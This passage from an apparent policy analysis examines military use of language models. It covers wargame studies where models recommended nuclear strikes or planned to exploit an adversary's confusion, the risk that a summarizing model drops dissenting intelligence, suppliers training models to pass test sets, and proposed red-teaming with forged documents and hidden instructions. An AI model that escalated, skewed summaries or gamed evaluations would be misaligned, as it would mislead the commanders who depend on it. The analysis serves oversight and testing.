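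The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency came from a setting that allows some randomness. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the share of nuclear answers for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

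These results come from single multiple-choice questions in English. A model could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message to the enemy. The researchers also did not ask human experts the same questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China did compare models with national security experts, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive.

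Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games but rare in the benchmark, although GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one such decision. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and each side's reactions to the other. A small chance of a terrible recommendation matters more if a staff consults the model many times during a crisis.

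### From playing a leader to briefing one

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Armed forces are more likely to use them to summarize reports and draft options, and games in which a model plays a president are weak evidence about that work. In the games, the model pursued victory and its choices took effect at once. A model that summarizes intelligence for a real president doesn't choose an action, but it could leave out a report that contradicts the others or change "possible" to "likely". A model that starts nuclear wars in a game might still write accurate summaries, and one that always recommends restraint might leave out the only report suggesting that an alarm was false.

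The games are also poor evidence about human leaders. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames are valuable because they reveal how people reason under pressure, so games between models provide data only on models. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely become training data.

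The experiments still show risks in buying and using these systems. Different models gave different advice in the same situation, so the choice of supplier could affect the advice a commander gets. An officer who asks only once may get an answer the model would not give again. Deadlines and threats to survival changed some models' choices, and an officer's questions in a real crisis would mention both.

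A small error in a summary could matter if it pushes a leader's estimate of the chance of attack past Schelling's threshold for striking first. Suppose the true chance is 15 percent, but a badly worded summary leads a president to believe it is 25 percent. If striking first is worthwhile only above 50 percent, the error changes nothing. If better enemy targeting has lowered the threshold to 20 percent, the same error makes a first strike look worthwhile. Fast adoption of targeting software could therefore make mistakes in office software more dangerous, even if neither program is authorized to fire weapons.

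A better experiment would test the summaries. Researchers could give a model 50 intelligence reports that point to an attack and one that casts doubt on it, then count how often the summary includes the dissenting report. They could repeat this with and without a deadline, and ask officers to make a decision using either the summary or the original reports. This would test the models in the job they are likely to have, and it would cost little compared with a military exercise.

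### Notification, incident channels and limits

The most dependable remedy is for a country to hide, move or protect the forces it would use to retaliate, which requires no agreement and gives its leaders more time to doubt a warning. Its rival may benefit too. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay written in 1960, Schelling (2005) compared two hostile countries to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling added that cooperation against surprise attack is compatible with ordinary military policy and might therefore win the support of the armed forces.

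Notification is the easiest form of cooperation. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Countries could similarly announce large drone exercises near a border so that rivals don't mistake them for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz class such steps as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits on weapons. They work well for events that a rival would see anyway, but are less useful for a new version of a targeting program, which no satellite can see and its owner will want to keep secret.

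When something goes wrong, rivals need a way to explain it quickly. The planned channel between the United States and China could do this for AI, and the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue. The White House statement used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version used "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue has taken place.

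Important details of the channel are still missing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel may also be in the wrong part of government for a military emergency. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials held their September AI talks during trade and economic consultations. If an armed drone crossed a border by mistake, its owner would need to reach the other side's commanders within minutes.

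Even a fast channel can't make a message believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one, and some models produced plans to exploit the resulting confusion. Real governments could make an explanation more convincing by grounding similar drones at once or sharing the flight records. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills would help create that habit and show whether anyone answered at night.

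Limits on particular uses of AI would do more, but they are hard to check. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test exists for AI. Schelling described the same difficulty with warning systems, since a rival can see the radar but not the rule for deciding when to respond. A ban on AI that recommends nuclear targets would therefore depend largely on trust. Limits on activities that a rival can observe, such as flying surveillance drones near the other side's missile bases or submarine patrol areas, look more practical.

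The country with the best targeting may not want such limits. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that while Schelling was developing his ideas about stability, he was also advising President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to pressure the Soviet Union over Berlin. A government that hopes to use its advantage in the same way has a reason to keep its rival worried. The United States would probably have to give up more than China under an agreement to protect both sides' forces from surveillance, since it appears to be ahead in finding targets. It might still accept one if it came to fear that a nervous rival would strike first.

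## When safety testing can still change a decision

The testing window is the period when a test is informative and its result can still change whether or how a force uses a system. If testers examine an early prototype, their results may not apply to the version that units receive. If they report after a headquarters has scrapped its old system, the commander may have no practical way to act on the findings.

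### How a testing window opens and closes

Safety testing can start to change a decision when testers can get a version close enough to the one that units will use. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the usual sequence for American weapons. Developmental testing gives engineers feedback on a design before production starts. Operational testing then checks whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, traditionally using the first small production batch, before the manufacturer moves to full production. For a major weapon, the time when testing can still change a decision is therefore mostly between the first batch and full production.

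Software tests need to closely match the conditions of use as well as the program itself. A language model that answers public test questions well may do worse when a command connects it to 179 sources of intelligence and gives it to tired officers. Testers need the same data and instructions as the command, and similar users.

Safety testing becomes less likely to change a decision as plans, contracts and habits come to depend on the system. Signs of this dependence include a cancelled older system, a smaller staff and officers who no longer practise the manual method. The change is usually gradual. A force that can no longer give up a system can still change how it uses it for a while, so a late test can still lead to a warning, a software fix or an extra reviewer. Central Command's continued use of Claude during the dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to stop using a system.

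A simple measure is the length of the window divided by the length of one test cycle, including the time to analyse the results and give them to whoever decides. Below 1, no complete test finishes in time. At 1, testers can find a fault but cannot check the repair. At 2 or more, they can find a fault, wait for a quick repair and test again. The ratio is only a planning aid, because when people start to depend on a system is always partly a matter of opinion.

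### A 90-day trial and the 30-day rule

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). Under the strategy, the department's AI office must agree with suppliers on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The Pentagon must treat the ability to meet that schedule as a primary criterion when it buys models. Strictly read, the rule requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a model within 30 days and does not require every unit to switch. But officials whose superiors measure "deployment velocity" have a reason to treat day 30 as a deadline.

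Suppose that a full trial of a new model takes 90 days, with 10 days to set it up, 60 days of use by a real staff and 20 days of analysis. The 90 days are an assumption, not an official standard. If the trial starts on the day of public release and deployment closes the window 30 days later, the measure is 30 divided by 90, or one third. By then the trial staff would have used the model for 20 of their 60 days, and nobody would have analysed the results.

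The Pentagon could improve that figure in several ways.

| Arrangement | Window | Test cycle | Window ÷ test cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial starts at public release, and deployment closes the window | 30 days | 90 days | 0.3 |
| The supplier hands over the model 60 days before release | 90 days | 90 days | 1 |
| Units can return to the old model for 150 days after deployment | 180 days | 90 days | 2 |
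| Testers run only a ten-day set of standard checks | 30 days | 10 days | 3 |

The ten-day checks look best in the table, but they would miss some kinds of fault. They suit errors that the model makes regardless of who is using it. Testers need to check about 300 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 answer in 100, and about 3,000 for an error that affects 1 in 1,000. Ten reviewers who each check 30 answers a day could finish 3,000 in ten days.

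Other faults appear only as people get used to the software. Officers may check a model's first answers carefully, then stop checking after two months of good ones. Adding reviewers can't shorten that period, so this part of the trial has to continue after deployment. Its results can still change the decision if units can go back to the old model.

### How much time each use leaves

The table below applies the measure to several uses of AI. The durations are guesses, meant to show which windows are short and which are long.

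| Use | Window opens when | Window closes when | Assumed window | Assumed test cycle | Window ÷ test cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language model for office work | The supplier hands over the release version | Staff build routines around it | 2 months | 3 months | 0.7 |
| Targeting software | A command can try it in a realistic exercise | The command drops its older systems | 2 years | 6 months | 4 |
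| Guidance for cheap drones | The first working batch arrives | The enemy adapts to it | 6 months | 2 weeks | 13 |
| Uncrewed wingmen for fighters | Early production aircraft fly | Full production begins | 4 years | 1 year | 4 |
| Units built around autonomous drones | A trial unit has nearly final equipment | The force fixes bases, careers and doctrine | 10 years | 1 year | 10 |

Safety testing has the least time to change decisions about office software, because it fits easily into existing organizations. Nobody has to create a unit or write doctrine before using it, so people can start before testers finish. GenAI.mil passed a million users within two months of launch, and a 90-day trial that began on launch day would have reported a month too late to influence them. Organizational fit therefore helps predict which uses a force must test soonest, as well as which it will adopt first.

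Safety testing has had more time to change decisions about targeting software, since the US Army tried Maven in exercises for two years before the Pentagon made it a permanent programme. But for a new language model inside Maven, that time is as short as it is for an office tool, and the model's mistakes can have much worse consequences.

Forces can test cheap drones by using them. If a batch fails, the unit loses a few thousand dollars, tells the manufacturer and tries the next version. This works as long as a pilot chooses the target, because most failures are misses. A drone that selects its own targets can fail by attacking friendly soldiers or civilians, so its makers need to find that kind of fault on a test range.

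New formations allow years for testing, but in the United States that period has barely begun because the planned Autonomous Warfare Command has no mature units to test. Large purchases and basing decisions could settle some questions before such units exist. Wargames and small trial units would give planners some evidence earlier, as they did for the US Navy's carriers.

The Pentagon has traditionally spent heavily on testing expensive hardware. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Aircraft and missiles deserve that scrutiny because their failures can kill people. But a testing system built around them will tend to be too slow for software with a testing window of a few weeks.

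### Whether an update reopens the window

Each update makes the old test results less informative. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in autonomous cars, where fixing one problem often creates another. Cars that developers trained on crash data learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more. A model that passed its trial in March could therefore fail at the same task in June, even if it had improved on average. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach no longer works for generative models.

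When a supplier updates a language model, safety testing can again affect whether to install the new version or keep the old one, as long as the supplier still supports the old one. By then, the staff's routines and perhaps its size depend on having a language model, so testing no longer affects whether to use one at all.

The Pentagon could not give every update a full trial. It has authorized eight AI companies for its most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models to evaluate a year. With 90-day trials, they would be running about eight at any time. A new model might also replace the one on trial before the results came in.

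A more practical method is to keep a set of past tasks with known answers and test every update on them. If the new version does about as well as the old one on each kind of task, units can install it while a longer trial continues. If it does noticeably worse on one kind, such as reading damage reports, the command can withhold it from that job. Testers would have to keep the tasks secret and replace some regularly, or suppliers might train their models to pass.

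All of this assumes that troops are using the same version that testers saw. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 helps because it requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The requirement is meant to prevent suppliers from interfering with operations, but it would also give testers notice of changes.

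### What the Pentagon can waive

The strongest testing rules come from Congress. Steckler summarizes a law that requires field tests of weapons, equipment and munitions "under realistic combat conditions", to establish whether typical military users could use them in combat. GAO explains that, for major weapons programmes, the law also requires the Pentagon's independent director of operational testing to approve the test plans. These rules suit missiles and aircraft. They probably don't cover a new language model on an office portal, and it is less clear how they apply to software that recommends targets.

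The Department of War's January strategy targets the rules below that level. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how reliably a model does what its users intend.

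President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for both speed and testing. Two of its four "pillars" are adoption, which requires agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay", and assurance, which requires them to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems. The memorandum does not contain the one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it. That 30-day rule comes from the January strategy.

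Kane and Chaudhry also object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are mostly right, though the memorandum does require the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. It also calls for plans for an AI test range if Congress funds one. It does not specify who will test each new model. The methods may remain classified, so outsiders may never learn whether officials met the deadline.

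The next table groups the requirements by source. The answers are interpretations of the texts, and government lawyers might disagree with some of them.

| Requirement | Source | Can the Pentagon waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic operational testing of major weapons, with independent approval of the plans | Statute | No, unless the law itself allows an exception |
| Independent oversight of fast-track programmes | Largely the testing director's choice | It can leave most of them off the list |
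| Extra tests and reviews that the Pentagon or a service added | Internal policy | Yes |
| Approval to run software on a network | Internal procedures under a federal security law | Probably the procedures, but not the law |
| Senior review of new autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for an urgent military need, but it must tell Congress |
| Testing under the assurance pillar | Presidential memorandum | Presumably not, though the president can change it |

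Another reason NSPM-11 is a weak guarantee is that, by its own terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If an agency did a token test, only the president or Congress could do much about it. Both the strategy and the memorandum leave the statutory duty to test intact, but testing also requires people to plan the tests and judge the results, and the Pentagon has far fewer of them than in early 2025.

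### Who is left to check the results

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* recounts. The services run most operational tests, but the office approves their plans, watches the tests, and assesses the weapon independently of the people who want to buy it.

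In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same review for a starting figure of 126, which may include posts that the table leaves out.

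The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO notes that the Army's new rifle was one of those dropped. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six at the lowest point and nearly four in January 2026. These averages make the office look better staffed than it is, because some posts are administrative and staff told GAO they now had to assess weapons outside their expertise.

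GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but that the smaller staff limited the "depth and breadth" of oversight. Staff said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. They had an interest in saying so because their jobs were at stake, but the loss of experts is documented. The cut also removed senior civilians whose rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes (GAO, quoted by Warren's office).

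Independent oversight of testing is weakest for the programmes designed to move fastest. The Pentagon has made more use of the middle tier of acquisition, a route intended to take programmes no more than five years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Its independent testing office received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to expand oversight of these programmes. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to GAO figures in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The services may be testing the other 95 or so well, but the independent office is not overseeing those tests. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could choose the fast route to avoid tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these programmes.

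Outsiders will find it harder to judge test results for themselves because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department says its cuts to the testing office will save money, but critics expect them to lead to expensive mistakes.

AI has a separate, even smaller oversight office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The Responsible AI programme, which is supposed to make them safe and trustworthy, had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The working council that coordinates the programme across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force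 officials told GAO that during that time they had struggled to learn from other parts of the department while building their own rules (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

The services are responsible for most of the detailed work, so three people did not have to check 378 systems alone. GAO's review of ten uses suggests that the services' own checks vary considerably. In four cases, the officials responsible said that none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten cases are too few to give a rate for the whole department. But a force that plans to deploy a model before finishing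 its trial needs continuous monitoring above all.

### The case for fielding sooner

The best case for shorter tests comes from Ukraine, which cut approval times for uncrewed systems from a year or more to as little as two weeks. If an attack drone is useful for six months before the enemy learns to jam it, a one-year test has a window-to-cycle ratio of 0.5. The drone is obsolete before it is approved, so the test protects nobody. A two-week test of the same drone has a ratio of 13.

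Waiting also leads to deaths in a war. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army loses two soldiers a day because it lacks a system. The system has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden fault that would kill 300 soldiers before anyone corrected it. A two-week test would catch 70 percent of such faults, and a 90-day test would catch all of them.

| Choice | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from the fault | Total in war | Total if there is no fighting during the test |
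|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Two-week test | 28 | 18 | 46 | 18 |
| 90-day test | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The short test is best in war, when the long one leads to three times as many expected deaths as no test, but the long test is best if the army is at peace during testing. The Pentagon's strategy tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", which in this example would lead them to choose the two-week test in peacetime and accept 18 expected deaths for no immediate benefit. Hegseth could reply that a war may start before a long test ends, and that a force can't build up its stocks and skills quickly. That argument is stronger for drones, which take time to manufacture, than for a language model that a command could install in a month if war approached.

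Soldiers have also died because equipment was rushed into service. In Vietnam, American marines had to rely on a rapidly fielded M16 that often failed, and in the early 2000s the US Army issued body armour it had not tested. Rushing a system can also slow adoption, because soldiers remember its failures. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and will work around it. Project Maven lost its first users in Somalia in a similar way.

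### Fire Scout and THAAD

Longer testing does not reliably produce better weapons, which makes the choice harder. The US Navy's uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter began as an answer to an urgent request in 2011, and the Navy awarded a $262 million contract the next year, but the aircraft did not receive clearance until 2019. A series of accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give the aircraft up.

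The tests evidently did not prevent the accidents. We can't tell from this history whether the testers missed a fault, the crews made mistakes or later changes caused the accidents. Testing also can't keep a system useful if the need for it changes over a decade.

The US Army signed the contract for THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in 1992, and testing began in 1995. Years of failures followed, which the manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008, and THAAD is now critical to the defence of American and allied forces in the Middle East. Some tests still failed after software upgrades as recently as 2020, so even a mature system needs new tests when its software changes.

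THAAD's early interceptors didn't work, and skipping the tests would only have put them in the field sooner. The 13 years between THAAD's first tests and its entry into service are therefore weak evidence against the testing bureaucracy. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals that a programme's original plans were unrealistic. The average major programme is now expected to take about 12 years to deliver its first capability, up from 10 in 2019. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, still gives a 12-year average.

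The more useful reform is to test earlier and more often. GAO found that leading companies involve testers while they are still planning a product, try successive versions and ask users about each one. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations along these lines to the Pentagon and the services. All were still open in March 2026, and the Navy had rejected one about involving users. Officials expected at that point to rewrite most of the relevant policies between the end of 2026 and January 2028. By the time they finish, the Pentagon could have gone through many generations of language models under its 30-day rule.

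### Tests to finish before people depend on a system

When time and testers are limited, a command should first run the tests whose results it could not act on after deployment. Tests for common errors in a model's answers can wait a little if users can report the errors and the supplier can fix them. Other tests lose most of their value once a system is in place.

- **Working without it.** Before a headquarters retires its old software or cuts its staff, it should run an exercise in which the new system fails for a day or a supplier withdraws it. If the staff can't continue, the commander can still keep some of the old arrangements.
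- **Catching its mistakes.** A command should run its exercises with planted errors in target lists, including outdated records, before it decides how many reviewers to keep.
- **Resisting deception.** Specialists should try to mislead the model with forged documents or hidden instructions before it gains access to classified data. A later discovery might come too late to recover the secrets.
- **Telling friend from enemy.** A drone that chooses its own targets needs trials against decoys, wrecks, civilians and friendly vehicles, with jamming, before any unit flies it near its own troops.
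- **Choosing the organization.** A force that plans drone units should let different versions compete in exercises, for example a separate drone brigade against drone companies inside ordinary brigades, before it assigns bases and careers.

Several of these would take no more than 30 days for a new model if the command prepared the cases beforehand. Comparing drone units would take years, but there is time for it. Operational testers could help design all of them, although the Pentagon would probably have to restore some of the posts it cut.

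The command also has to decide in advance what result would change its decision. For instance, it might agree to keep the old model if officers using the new one miss 5 percent more of the planted errors, and it might name the person who will make that decision. Setting the limit afterwards is much harder, because by then the new model has enthusiastic users and someone has promised a superior that it will arrive on day 30.
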